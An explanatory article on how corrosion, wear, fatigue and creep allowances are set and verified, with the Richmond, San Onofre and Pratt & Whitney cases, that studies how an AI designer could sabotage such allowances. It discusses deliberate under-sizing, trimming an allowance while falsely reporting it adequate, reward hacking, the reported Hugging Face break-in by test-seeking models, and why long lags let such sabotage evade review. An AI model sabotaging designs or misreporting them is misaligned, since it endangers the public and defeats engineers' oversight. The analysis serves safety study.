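# Sabotage of corrosion, wear, fatigue and creep allowances in AI-produced engineering designs

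## What is a degradation allowance, and what would it mean to sabotage one?

A degradation allowance is any provision in an engineering design for damage that builds up in service. It can be extra metal in the wall of a tank, a fixed number of flights after which an airline must scrap an engine disk, or the amount of play at which a mechanic must replace a bearing. The design life is the period, or the number of load cycles, over which a component should stay safe. The margin is the difference between what the component can bear at a given time and what engineers expect it to bear then. An allowance of the right size keeps the margin above zero through the design life.

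An AI designer is an AI system that chooses or calculates values in an engineering design, with or without human review. It can get an allowance wrong by mistake, as people do, but the narrower worry is that it might set one too low on purpose. The product would then pass its tests when new and fail years later.

### Corrosion, wear, fatigue and creep

Corrosion is the loss of metal through chemical attack, as in rusting. Designers usually provide for it with a corrosion allowance, which is extra wall thickness so that enough metal remains after the expected loss. Wear is mechanical loss, as when two parts rub together or grit in a fluid scours the inside of a pipe bend. Designers can add metal for wear too, but the European Union's law on pressure equipment, *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), also lists liners, cladding and replaceable parts. A moving part often has a wear limit, which is the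 amount of lost material or play at which someone must replace the part.

Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. Fatigue life is the number of load cycles a component survives before cracking makes it unsafe, and engineers can set that limit very early in a crack's growth. For rotating parts in aircraft engines, the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) equates the life limit with the minimum number of flight cycles that will start a crack about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep, both under a millimetre.

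Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. DoITPoMS, a University of Cambridge collection of teaching material, puts the threshold temperature at roughly 0.4 times the metal's melting point, with both measured in kelvin. For iron, that is about 450 °C, well within the range of a power-station boiler. Above the threshold, metal can keep deforming under loads too small to deform it permanently when cold. A component's creep life is how long it lasts in these conditions before the stretching breaks it.

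### Strength on the first day and on the last

TWI's *How can failure of pipelines and pressure vessels be prevented?*, a guide from a British welding research organisation, lists buckling, overload and fast fracture among the failures that can happen as soon as a structure is in place, and fatigue, corrosion and creep among those that happen only after a period in service. A component therefore has to be strong enough both when new and at the end of its design life, and the evidence for the two is very different.

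In a made-up example, a steel pressure vessel needs a wall 10 mm thick to hold its working pressure. The designer expects the contents to remove 0.1 mm a year for 20 years, and so specifies 12 mm. If the true rate is 0.3 mm a year, the wall will thin to 10 mm in less than seven years, and only 6 mm would remain at year 20. The corrosion rate is a life assumption, meaning any input used to predict how long a part will last. Other life assumptions include load history, operating temperature and the smallest crack that an inspector can detect.

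Before the vessel goes into service, the manufacturer fills it with water and raises the pressure. The European Union's directive requires a test pressure of at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, or 1.25 times a figure that also accounts for temperature, whichever is greater. For common steels, the same annex limits the general stress in the wall to two thirds of the yield limit, the stress at which metal starts to deform permanently. Since 1.43 times two thirds is about 0.95, a wall of exactly 10 mm, with no corrosion allowance, reaches at most 95% of yield during the test if the vessel works near room temperature. The 12 mm wall reaches about 79%, so both walls pass.

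PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, describes the test after construction in *Hydrostatic Pressure Testing* as a check on materials and construction methods. It was not designed to measure an allowance. For hazardous-liquid pipelines, the test lasts at least four hours at 125% of the maximum operating pressure, plus another four at 110% where the pipe is out of sight. Eight hours of water pressure cannot reproduce decades of corrosion. According to TWI, a proof test also takes no account of cracks that grow later.

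A passed test gives some information about the future because it shows that no flaw large enough to burst the vessel at the test pressure was present that day. An engineer can use that limit to calculate how long the remaining flaws would take to grow to failure. PHMSA refers to studies that support extended service after a test, provided nothing such as corrosion or aggressive pressure cycles speeds up crack growth. Where defects do grow, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Pressure ratios key to effectiveness; in-line inspection complements* (2000), a pass often demonstrates fitness for only a short time. How long a pass remains valid therefore depends on the growth rate, which is itself a life assumption.

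Some tests also check how a design will hold up at the end of the equipment's service life. Where a manufacturer validates a design by experiment, the European Union's directive calls for creep or fatigue tests on a representative sample, with hold times at stated temperatures or a stated number of load cycles. But engineers choose those temperatures and cycles based on the specified service conditions, so if the expected load history is wrong, the calculation and the test can both be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one false input or tool defeats several safeguards at once.

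### From design to retirement

Most assumptions about a vessel's life enter at the design stage. The buyer states the contents, pressure, temperature and years of service, and the designer turns these into a corrosion rate, a number of heating and cooling cycles and a thickness. European law is much more exact about the strength of a new vessel than about how it degrades. It specifies the test pressure to two decimal places, but for corrosion it requires only "adequate allowance or protection" where necessary, wording that the European Union's current text keeps. The size of the corrosion allowance has to come from technical standards and company practice.

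In review, a second engineer usually repeats the strength calculation. The American Petroleum Institute's piping inspection code, as reproduced in IADC's drilling-industry glossary entry *Corrosion Allowance*, says that the corrosion allowance is not used in design strength calculations. Similarly, in European guidance on simple pressure vessels, UNM's *Corrosion allowance* (2018) treats the legal minimum wall thickness as a separate requirement, with any allowance added to it. A reviewer who recalculates the example vessel's strength perfectly will therefore confirm the 10 mm needed for strength but not the 2 mm corrosion allowance. Verifying the allowance requires an independent check of the corrosion rate, through a recalculation or test that does not share the original's inputs, software or author.

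During manufacture, fabricators trace the material, weld it under approved procedures and examine the joints. All of this work compares the vessel with the drawing, so if the drawing shows 11 mm, that thickness is correct as far as they can tell.

An outside body may be involved at acceptance. Under one European approval route, Module A2, the manufacturer controls its own production and a notified body (an organisation that a member state has appointed to assess conformity) monitors the final assessment. CABF (2025), a forum of such bodies, lists the parts of that assessment: a visual inspection with an examination of documents, a pressure test of each item, and an inspection of safety devices where relevant. Someone reading the documents might question an assumption about service life, but the pressure test does not check such assumptions. Other routes involve a notified body in the design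 itself, so the number of outsiders who see the corrosion rate depends partly on the route.

The vessel then goes to its user with instructions. The directive says these should point out, for example, the design hours at specified temperatures for creep, the design cycles at specified stress levels for fatigue, and the design allowance for corrosion. These figures are mostly the results of the life calculation. A plant engineer who reads "2 mm" cannot tell from that figure alone whether the designer expected 0.1 mm a year for 20 years or 0.2 mm a year for ten.

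Nobody compares the assumption with the real vessel until it is in service, when inspectors measure the wall and look for cracks. The inspection interval is the time or number of cycles allowed between two examinations. *Plant ageing*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the owner's options after an inspection as re-rating, repair, scrapping, or a justified case for continued service. It also says that ageing is about what people know of the equipment's condition, not how old the equipment is.

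Other industries show their assumptions about service life to more people. The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007) requires an engine maker to set a maximum number of flight cycles, by a procedure the regulator has approved, for each part whose failure is likely to endanger the engine or the aircraft. An engineering plan has to show, from validated analysis, test or service experience, that the loads, material properties and operating conditions are well enough known. A manufacturing plan and a service management plan then maintain the same attributes through production, maintenance and repair until the part is withdrawn. US nuclear law also gives such calculations a name. The licence-renewal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, define "time-limited aging analyses" as those that consider the effects of ageing and rest on assumptions tied to the current operating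 term. An operator seeking renewal therefore has a list of the assumptions that the extra years might break.

### Sabotage, honest error and trimming

Suppose the design for the example vessel specifies an 11 mm wall when it should specify 12 mm. The missing millimetre could have come about in at least three ways, and the steel would look the same in each case.

The wall may be too thin because of an honest error. The designer may have taken the corrosion rate from a table for a milder fluid, or the buyer may have changed the process after the calculation was finished.

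Or the designer may have been an optimiser, software that searches for whatever scores best on a stated objective. If it is told to minimise weight while passing a strength check that ignores the corrosion allowance, it will remove that metal because it only adds weight. Raj, in *Why OpenAI’s rogue agent has the tech world worried*, describes the general pattern, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that meets its objective as written but not as intended. A human engineer under pressure to cut cost can do much the same.

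The remaining case is sabotage, which is a deliberate flaw. The designer has the right value, or could easily get it, but sets a lower one because it will lead to failure. An AI designer meets this definition if the prospect of failure explains its choice, meaning that it would have picked another number if this one had led to no harm. It does not have to be conscious or malicious in the human sense.

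One way to separate the three is to ask what change would restore the missing metal. Better data would correct the honest error, and adding wall thickness at year 20 to the objective would correct the optimiser. Neither remedy can be relied on against a saboteur, who already has the data and intends the shortfall. Checkers cannot always run this test, least of all years later when the software is gone, but it shows that the three differ in the repairs they need as well as in blame.

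The boundary between sabotage and a side effect of optimisation is not always clear. An AI designer might trim the allowance to save weight, represent internally that the result is too thin, and still report it as adequate to get through review. On a strict reading this is a side effect of optimisation, because the AI is not trying to make the vessel fail, but the false report is deliberate. The vessel's owner would probably care about the concealment nearly as much as about actual sabotage.

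A degradation allowance cut deliberately seems harder for a checker to catch than one cut by an optimiser pursuing a harmless objective. An optimiser trims metal wherever its objective gives no reason to keep it, so a checker who reads the objective can predict where the cuts will be, and should find them in every design from the same tool. A deliberate flaw need not follow any such pattern. *Perils of independent, artificial minds*, an editorial in the Hindustan Times, argues the opposite about AI in general, that malice can be identified and defended against and that damage done in pursuit of a harmless objective is the harder problem. It responds to the 2026 break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that, on the editorial's account, were only pursuing a better test score.

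### What the lag makes difficult

The lag is the time between a design decision and the event or measurement that shows it was wrong. If a bracket is too weak, testing it on a rig may reveal this in an afternoon. For a corrosion allowance, the lag can be decades, which creates three difficulties.

On the day of acceptance there is no damage to find, so a checker can either examine the reasoning behind the allowance or wait for the metal to change. Repeated testing in service helps, but for pipe seams that deteriorate with time, PHMSA's *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing* says that the intervals must be short enough to prevent a failure between tests, and that choosing them takes a reliable model of defect growth. A false growth rate could therefore weaken both the original design and the test schedule that should catch the problem.

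Attributing a failure to a sabotaged allowance would be difficult, because old equipment often fails for ordinary reasons. HSE's *Plant Ageing Study* attributed 173 reported losses of containment in Britain between 1996 and 2008 to ageing plant, 5.5% of all such events, and warned that the true number could be much higher because the reports contained so little information about underlying causes. In the European database of major accidents, the study put the share at 28%, or 96 incidents between 1980 and 2006. If investigators often cannot tell from the reports whether age was a factor, they will rarely be able to tell whether the corrosion rate used in a design was an honest mistake or deliberately too low, unless somebody kept the design records.

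The last difficulty is getting feedback on whether the designer deserves trust. People normally judge an engineer by how the work turns out, and a long lag leaves them few results to judge. Aviation regulators faced a version of this problem without considering sabotage. Before the 2007 engine rule, the FAA asked its advisers for a "closed loop system" to link design assumptions to how a part is manufactured and maintained. Even such a system can give feedback only as fast as the damage develops. An AI designer might complete thousands of designs before the first is old enough to show a bad allowance, and by then the AI's owner may well have replaced it.

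A short search of research preprints and news coverage found no public case of an AI system deliberately setting a degradation allowance too low, or sabotaging an engineering design in any comparable way. This is mildly reassuring about AI designers today, but the search was narrow, and a component with a bad 20-year allowance can't be expected to fail in its second or third year. In the neighbouring field of AI research, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models "do not appear to sabotage on their own", though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

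## How are corrosion and wear allowances set?

Designers calculate the wall of a pressure vessel in two parts, the metal that holds the pressure and the corrosion allowance, and add the two figures. For a cylinder whose wall is thin compared with its radius, the thickness needed for pressure is

t = P × R / S

where P is the internal pressure, R is the radius and S is the allowable stress, the highest stress that the design code permits in that steel at that temperature. The formula comes from balancing forces. Picture a cut along the cylinder that splits it into two half-pipes. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of 2PR on every unit of length, and the two edges of the wall can resist with 2tS. The American code for boilers and pressure vessels refines this by dividing by SE − 0.6P instead of S. E, which is at most 1, penalises welds that the fabricator has not fully examined,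 and 0.6P corrects for the thickness of the wall.

The corrosion allowance is simply the expected corrosion rate multiplied by the design life:

c = r × L

The 10 mm wall in the earlier example would suit a vessel with a 1 m radius that works at 1.4 megapascals (about 14 times atmospheric pressure) and is made of steel with an allowable stress of 140 megapascals. If the designer again assumes a loss of 0.1 mm a year, but over 30 years instead of 20, the allowance is 3 mm and the drawing shows 13 mm. If the true rate is 0.3 mm a year, corrosion uses up the allowance in 10 years. By year 30 it has removed 9 mm, leaving 4 mm of wall.

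The vessel would probably look fine in year 10. The allowable stress is well below the yield limit, so the 10 mm includes a safety factor. If the steel yields at 260 megapascals, a typical figure for pressure vessels, the wall does not reach that stress until it is about 5.4 mm thick, around year 25. From year 10 to year 25, the vessel has less and less protection against a pressure surge or an undetected crack, and it may show no outward sign.

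A checker can confirm the inputs to the pressure calculation fairly easily. The radius is on the drawing, the allowable stress is in the code, and the pressure should agree with the relief valve setting. The corrosion rate has no such reference, because it depends on the fluid, the temperature, the flow and the exact composition of the metal. Instead of calculating an allowance from the corrosion rate, many companies add a customary figure, often 3 mm for carbon steel (ordinary steel with little alloying metal). An unusually small allowance would then stand out, but the customary figure may be too small for a particular fluid.

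### Where the corrosion rate comes from

Designers often start from published tables and charts. For hot oil that contains sulphur, refineries use the modified McConomy curves, which plot the corrosion rate of several steels against temperature. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) uses these curves to compare materials. In that comparison, carbon steel corrodes about nine times faster than steel with 9% chromium and about 120 times faster than stainless steel with 18% chromium. Such charts are better for choosing between materials than for predicting how fast a particular pipe will corrode, because each curve gives a single rate at each temperature for a class of steels that can differ a great deal.

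Engineers can measure the corrosion rate more directly by weighing a coupon, a small strip of the chosen metal, leaving it in the fluid itself for weeks or months, then cleaning it and weighing it again. Dividing the lost mass by the metal's density, the exposed area and the time gives an average rate. A steel coupon with a surface area of 50 square centimetres, corroding at 0.1 mm a year, loses about one gram in 90 days. A 90-day test covers less than 1% of a 30-year life, and conditions during the test may not be typical. Fresh steel often corrodes faster until a layer of scale forms, and the plant may later switch to a more corrosive feed.

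The longest records come from similar plants already in service. Their thickness readings reflect the effects of actual shutdowns, feeds and temperatures, but only at the places where someone took measurements. The older plant may also have run cooler than the new one will, or used steel from a different mill.

An error in the corrosion or wear rate changes the predicted life by the same factor, and the rate is often uncertain by a factor of two or three when the designer has only tables or short tests.

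### Why an average rate can mislead

A vessel leaks at its thinnest point, whatever its average thickness. Some fluids attack steel in pits, small holes that deepen while the surrounding surface barely changes. A coupon that develops pits may lose very little mass, so its average corrosion rate will look low. Engineers therefore also measure the deepest pit and divide its depth by the average loss of thickness, a ratio called the pitting factor. In the example vessel, an average loss of 0.1 mm a year and a pitting factor of five mean the deepest pit grows by 0.5 mm a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass through the 3 mm allowance in six years and the whole 13 mm wall in 26. The vessel would then leak, though one narrow pit might not burst it.

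Flow causes variation over larger distances. Fast or turbulent fluid can strip away the scale that protects the steel and bring fresh corrosive chemicals to the surface. In pipes, metal loss is usually fastest at elbows and other fittings for this reason, as CSB explains, and inspectors place most of their regular measuring points there. This works if the pieces of pipe differ mainly in the flow they receive. If the steel also differs from one piece to the next, the elbows may not be the thinnest part.

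### Richmond, 2012: the wrong pieces of pipe

On 6 August 2012, a section of pipe about 52 inches (1.3 m) long burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The pipe was carrying light gas oil, a product of crude oil, at close to 640 °F (about 340 °C). Vapour from the escaping oil engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All 19 survived, and six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from surrounding communities sought medical treatment.

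The cause was sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the wall. Small amounts of silicon in the steel slow the reaction. According to the CSB, carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon by weight can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The piece that burst contained 0.01%. The elbow immediately upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned considerably less, although the same oil had passed through both.

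Both pieces met the specification the refinery had bought them under, because it set no minimum for silicon. Investigators took 12 samples from this pipe and an adjoining one, and six contained less than 0.10% silicon. In the mid-1980s, pipe makers began to meet a stricter specification as well, but more than 95% of the 144 refineries then operating in the United States had been built earlier.

According to CSB (2013), the pipe was installed in 1976 and was in service for 36 years. Its wall was 0.322 inches (8.2 mm) thick when new. Chevron monitored the 8-inch pipe at 19 points, most of which had historically been on fittings such as elbows. Carbon steel fittings generally contain more silicon than straight pipe because of how they are made, and silicon helps steel resist this corrosion. Most of the readings therefore came from the parts likely to corrode slowest. They indicated that the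 pipe could run safely through 2016, and they may well have been accurate for the pieces measured.

An inspector had found the thinning piece ten years before the fire. While supervising measurements on the elbow in 2002, he asked the contractors to measure the straight pipe on either side because of a recent Chevron study of corrosion. The piece had lost about a third of its original wall thickness. The result went into a history note in the inspection database, but nobody entered it in the part that tracked monitoring points or measured the piece again. Chevron added 12 monitoring points on straight pipe in 2011, but none on this piece.

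Even that reading would not have predicted the date of the failure. A loss of a third of the wall in 26 years averages about 0.1 mm a year. At that rate, the pipe would still have had about 4.4 mm (0.17 inches) of wall in 2012, above the 0.14 inches at which Chevron's rules called for an engineering evaluation, but CSB found the burst piece extremely thin. Either corrosion had accelerated after 2002, or the reading had missed the thinnest part. Chevron's corrosion manual warned that gradual increases in temperature or sulphur could multiply the corrosion rate before anyone recognised the change.

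The thickness limit was also open to error. Readings in 2011 suggested that the pipe would fall below 0.14 inches before the next major shutdown, in 2016. Chevron had calculated a structural minimum of 0.036 inches for one small component. It applied that figure to the full length of the 8-inch pipe to justify lowering the alert thickness to 0.1 inches, which allowed the pipe to stay in service. The American Petroleum Institute's default minimum for pipe of this size in cooler service was 0.11 inches. CSB concluded that using the default should have triggered a discussion of replacement. Chevron did not require several people to formally review changes to the limit before they were made.

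The refining industry had known about the effect of low silicon since at least 1974. In 2009, Chevron's metallurgists recommended measuring every component in pipes like this one. The refinery's planning group rejected proposals to do this or to replace the pipe, partly because the existing readings did not show an urgent need. Recalculating the remaining life from those readings would have given the same reassuring answer, so the useful check was which components had been measured to get the corrosion rate.

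Comparison with a similar plant might not have helped either. A metallurgical study released by CSB found about the same general extent of corrosion in the equivalent pipe at Chevron's El Segundo refinery as at Richmond. The obvious difference was that one Richmond component had corroded much further. Silicon is also hard to measure in the field, and CSB describes many portable instruments as inadequate for this. CSB's *Status Change Summary*, which tracks its recommendations to the American Petroleum Institute, records that the board asked for a rule that refineries either inspect every component in such pipes once or replace the pipe with more resistant steel.

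### Wear and its coefficient

Wear has a formula of much the same kind. In 1953 the British physicist John Archard proposed that the volume of material lost is proportional to the load pressing two surfaces together, multiplied by the distance they slide and divided by the hardness of the softer one:

V = K × F × s / H

V is the volume lost, F the load, s the sliding distance, H the hardness and K the wear coefficient, which has no units. Surfaces that look smooth touch only at the tips of microscopic bumps, and the load divided by the hardness is roughly the area of real contact. K can then stand for the fraction of contacts that shed a particle as the surfaces slide. Most shed nothing, so textbook values of K are small, from around one in a hundred for clean, dry metals to less than one in a million for well-lubricated ones.

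An engineer can measure the load, distance and hardness quite accurately. The wear coefficient, K, covers everything else, including the lubricant, the oxide on the metal, the temperature and any debris trapped between the surfaces. A small change in one of these can break down a protective film and turn mild wear into severe wear, raising K by a factor of a hundred or more. Even tests repeated under nominally identical conditions can give values of K that differ several-fold. A handbook value of K therefore needs the same scrutiny as a corrosion rate from a table, and a checker should know what materials, lubricant and temperature the original test used.

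To set a wear limit, a designer needs the depth of wear, which comes from dividing both sides of the formula by the area of contact:

h = K × p × s / H

where h is the depth and p is the contact pressure. Take a bearing with a pressure of 1 megapascal, a lining with a hardness of 1,000 megapascals and 1,000 km of sliding a year. If K is one in ten million, the lining loses 0.1 mm a year. Suppose that the shaft starts to hit other parts once 0.5 mm has gone. A mechanic who checks the bearing annually must replace it before that point, because another 0.1 mm will wear away before the next check and the gauge may be wrong by 0.05 mm. Subtracting both from 0.5 mm gives a wear limit of 0.35 mm. If the true K is three times higher, a bearing that measures just under the limit loses 0.3 mm in the following year and passes 0.5 mm well before the mechanic returns. The same false coefficient has made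 both the predicted life and the wear limit unsafe.

### San Onofre: tubes that should not have touched

At the San Onofre nuclear power station in California, the error was in predicting whether parts would rub together at all. Southern California Edison, which ran the station, bought new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for two reactors, Units 2 and 3. Each generator held 9,727 thin U-shaped tubes. Hot water from the reactor flowed through the tubes and boiled the water around them. The tube walls were 0.043 inches (1.1 mm) thick, and the gaps between neighbouring tubes were about 0.25 inches (6 mm).

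Steam and water flowing across tubes make them vibrate. Above a critical velocity the vibration can grow rapidly, which is called fluid-elastic instability. Designers guard against it by calculating a stability ratio, the flow velocity divided by the critical velocity, and keeping it below 1. For San Onofre, Mitsubishi calculated the flow with one program, FIT-III, and entered the results in another, FIVATS, to calculate the vibration.

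According to *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), an inspection report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, FIT-III underestimated the velocities in the curved part of the tubes by a factor of 2.5 to 3. It also underestimated the amount of steam in the mixture, and so overestimated the fluid's density by the same factor. Together these errors made the stability ratios 20% to 40% lower than those from ATHOS, a program from the US electricity industry's research institute. The ratios were off by less than the velocities because denser fluid exerts more force, so the density error partly cancelled the velocity error. The remaining error left a few tubes with no margin against instability and most with much less than the designers intended.

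Much of the velocity error came from one distance. The American design code gives the velocity in the gaps between tubes as

Vg = Va × P / (P − D)

where Va is the velocity the fluid would have if the tubes were absent, P is the spacing between tube centres and D is the tube diameter. (P here is a distance, unrelated to the pressure in the vessel formula.) For this arrangement the code called for a spacing of 1.0 inch. FIT-III used 1.73 inches, measured in a different direction across the same triangular pattern. With tubes 0.75 inches across, the right spacing multiplies Va by 4 and the wrong one by about 1.77. That alone makes the calculated velocity too low by a factor of about 2.3, most of the discrepancy that the regulator found.

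Owners expect steam generators to last for decades. Unit 3 returned to power with new steam generators on 18 February 2011, and less than a year later, on 31 January 2012, an alarm showed that a tube was leaking. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half of what the licence allowed, but it was growing, so the operators shut the reactor down.

Inspectors then found more than 160 tubes in each Unit 3 generator with long wear marks where neighbouring tubes had rubbed together. The station's rules required any tube that had lost over 35% of its wall thickness to be repaired or plugged, and more than half of these marks were deeper than that. Some tubes that had not yet leaked had lost as much as 99%. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012) describes another requirement, that tubes withstand three times the normal pressure difference across their walls. Eight of the 129 tubes chosen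 for pressure tests in Unit 3 failed, and the leaking one failed at 54% of the required test pressure.

Unit 2 had the same design and nearly the same flow conditions but far less wear, even though its generators had run for the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power, against about one year for Unit 3. Careful re-examination found only two tubes with this kind of wear, which was about 14% deep in each. Mitsubishi suggested that better control of dimensions at its factory had made the wear in Unit 3 worse, because the more uniform parts left the bars meant to steady the tubes pressing on them less firmly. In the vessel example, a rate three times too low cuts the life to a third, but here a velocity error of about the same size crossed a threshold and cut the life from decades to months.

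### How the error passed review

The wrong spacing was visible in Mitsubishi's reports, which gave both distances, 1.0 and 1.73 inches. Edison approved one of the reports in January 2008 and the other in April. But a research centre within Mitsubishi ran FIT-III and passed the results to a separate design department, which entered them in FIVATS. NRC found that Mitsubishi had not verified these figures when one group handed them over to the other. Each group could do its own part competently without noticing that the velocities needed converting.

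Edison's staff questioned FIT-III's results at design meetings, and outside consultants raised concerns with Mitsubishi. According to the NRC, Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of those concerns, and Edison eventually accepted the design. When Mitsubishi compared the velocities with those in its other generators, it chose machines it had also designed with FIT-III, so the comparison could easily repeat the error. This was a common-cause error that arose without any intent to deceive.

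Some of the safety factors were weaker than they looked. Mitsubishi multiplied FIT-III's velocities by 1.5 and described this as an extra precaution, but NRC found that the program's results matched test data only with the multiplier. Mitsubishi had not tested a mock-up of this particular design. Edison asked for the margin against flow instability in its specification but set no limit for the stability ratio. Designers had traditionally assumed that U-shaped tubes were too stiff to vibrate dangerously in the plane of the bend, but these tubes vibrated in that plane. Tubes in American reactors had not previously damaged each other in this way.

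A second program, ATHOS, exposed the problem once people applied it to this design. For one tube that several analyses covered, FIT-III gave a peak velocity of 2.5 metres per second. After the leak, Mitsubishi's ATHOS model gave 5.6 and the regulator's gave 5.2. Edison's specification had given Mitsubishi the option of updating the station's existing ATHOS model, so an independent check was possible before manufacture, but it would have had to use the real design. Mitsubishi gave NRC a comparison from 2002 in which FIT-III and ATHOS both agreed well with measurements from a French test rig.

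## How are fatigue and creep lives predicted?

Corrosion and wear remove metal, so a designer can allow for them by adding millimetres of thickness. A part that is cracking or creeping often keeps nearly its full thickness until late in its life. The designer therefore specifies a life, in load cycles or hours, and chooses a stress low enough for the part to reach it. If a corrosion rate is 10% higher than the designer assumed, the allowance runs out about 9% sooner. Fatigue and creep lives are much more sensitive to their inputs. Underestimating the stress by 10%, or the temperature by 10 °C, can cut the life by a third or a half.

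### The stress-life curve

To measure fatigue life, engineers load a specimen over and over between two fixed stresses and count the cycles until it breaks. They repeat this at several stress levels and plot the results as a stress-life curve. On logarithmic axes much of the curve is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

N = A / S^m

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress range (the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle), and A and m are constants that engineers fit to the tests. The exponent m is about 3 for many welded joints, which contain small crack-like flaws from the start. It is usually higher for smooth machined parts, where most of the life goes into starting a crack.

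If a designer calculates a stress range of 100 megapascals in a bracket and the true figure is 110, the bracket will fail earlier than predicted. At m = 3, its life is shorter by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.33, so it lasts about 75% as long as predicted. At m = 5, it lasts about 62% as long. An error of this size is easy to make at corners, holes and welds, where stress is highest and hardest to calculate.

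Many steels tested in dry air have an endurance limit, a stress range below which they seem never to break. Salt water and other corrosive fluids usually remove this limit. A designer who applies a limit from dry-air tests to a wet part may predict an unlimited life when the actual life is finite, so a checker needs to know the specimens' test environment as well as their material.

### Adding up different loads

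Real parts rarely see one stress range. A crane lifts light and heavy loads, and an aircraft wing meets gusts of every size. Engineers first break the irregular history into separate cycles with a standard counting procedure, then add up the damage with Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles the part will see at one stress range, and N₁ is the number that would break it at that range alone. The other terms are the same ratio for the other stress ranges. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

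Say the bracket would survive a million cycles at 100 megapascals. With m = 3 it would survive 125,000 at 200 megapascals, because doubling the stress divides the life by eight. If the bracket goes through 40,000 of the smaller cycles and 2,500 of the larger each year, the smaller ones use up 4% of its life per year and the larger ones 2%, so it should last about 17 years. The larger loads make up 6% of the cycles but do a third of the damage, and a load history that left them out would give a predicted life of 25 years.

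Miner's rule is a rough approximation because it ignores the order of the loads, which affects how long a part lasts. One very high load can stretch the metal at the tip of a crack, and the surrounding metal then squeezes that zone and slows the crack for a while. A high load can also start a crack that smaller loads would never have started. In tests with mixed loads, parts have broken when the rule's sum, D, was anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 3. Some design codes therefore require D to stay well below 1.

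### From a test life to a safe life

Specimens cut from the same bar and tested under the same load can differ several-fold in life. To allow for this, engineers divide the life measured in a test by a scatter factor to get a safe life. If a full-size component breaks after 60,000 simulated flights and the scatter factor is 3, airlines must retire components of that type after 20,000 flights. Factors between about 3 and 5 are common in aircraft work, and the right value depends on how many parts the maker tested and how much their lives vary.

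A scatter factor can cover much of the random variation. Suppose that two thirds of components have lives within a factor of 1.4 of the typical life, and that lives follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About one component in 80 would fail before 20,000 flights, allowing for the chance that the tested component was unusually strong. That is far too many for a critical part, which is one reason to test more parts or choose a larger factor.

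The same factor gives much less protection against a false life assumption. If stresses in service are 10% higher than in the test, then at m = 5 the typical component lasts only 62% as long as the test suggested. The real scatter factor is then about 1.9, although the certificate would still show 3, and about one component in ten would fail before retirement. A checker therefore has to compare the test loads with the expected service loads before relying on the factor.

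### Starting from a crack

A safe-life calculation assumes that the metal is as sound as the metal in the tests. In the damage tolerance approach, the engineer instead assumes that a crack is already present in the worst place, as large as the largest that inspectors might have missed, and calculates how long it would take to grow to a dangerous size. The US Air Force adopted this approach in the 1970s, after one of its F-111 aircraft lost a wing in 1969 with only about a hundred hours of flight, because of a flaw in a steel forging that inspectors had not found.

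The calculation uses the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris, who helped to develop it in the early 1960s:

da/dN = B × (ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth of the crack in one cycle, a is the crack's length, and B and m are constants for the metal. ΔK is the range of stress intensity, which measures how severely the load strains the metal at the crack's tip:

ΔK = Y × S × √(πa)

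where S is again the stress range and Y depends on the shape of the part and the crack. A longer crack has a higher ΔK and so grows faster, which raises ΔK again.

Adding up the growth cycle by cycle gives the life. If m = 3 and Y stays constant, the number of cycles is proportional to

1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁

where a₀ is the starting length and a₁ the length at which the part breaks. In a typical structural steel under a stress range of 100 megapascals, a crack takes around 1.3 million cycles to grow from 1 mm to 25 mm. It spends 37% of that time reaching 2 mm and 69% reaching 5 mm. If the crack was really 2 mm long at the start, the part therefore loses 37% of its predicted life. Changing the final length from 25 mm to 50 mm would add only 7%. For this calculation, a checker should worry much more about the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find than about the metal's toughness, which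 helps to determine the final length.

The stress range is still raised to the power m, so the 10% error has the same effect as before. B adds further uncertainty, because a corrosive fluid can make cracks grow several times faster and very short cracks often grow faster than the law predicts. Engineers also use the calculated growth period to decide how often to inspect the part.

### Pratt & Whitney's contaminated discs

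The American engine maker Pratt & Whitney has spent several years dealing with turbine discs whose metal may have been less sound than assumed in their life limits. Its geared turbofan powers many of Airbus's A320neo airliners. Some discs in the engine's hot core are made from metal powder. Makers spray molten alloy into fine droplets, let them freeze and press the resulting powder into solid metal at high temperature. A foreign particle in the powder ends up inside the disc, where it can start a crack much earlier than one would form in clean metal.

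According to AirInsight, an aviation news site, the powder contained microscopic iron particles. This contamination was the root cause of a March 2020 failure in which parts of a V2500, an older engine type, burst through the casing. Investigators later found that the problem extended to the geared turbofan. Aviation Week's *Flight Friday* (2026) dates Pratt's disclosure to 2023, and it came in July. AirInsight reported that the company's first announcement concerned turbine discs in engines built until early 2021. The suspect parts later included high-pressure compressor discs, and AirInsight gives their production dates as the last quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2021.

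Because of the contamination, airlines could no longer count on running each disc to its original life limit, and had to remove engines early for ultrasonic inspection and newer discs. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA then required repeated inspections. According to AirInsight, Pratt's parent company RTX expected some limits on flight cycles for the smaller versions of the engine, used on the Airbus A220 and Embraer's E2 jets, but thought it could do the work during shop visits airlines had already planned.

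In September 2023, Pratt added 600 to 700 engine removals to the 1,200 it had already announced. RTX estimated the gross cost at $6 billion to $7 billion. Aviation Week reported that the company expected to take about 300 days to return an engine to the wing, with grounded aircraft peaking at 650 and averaging 350 through 2026.

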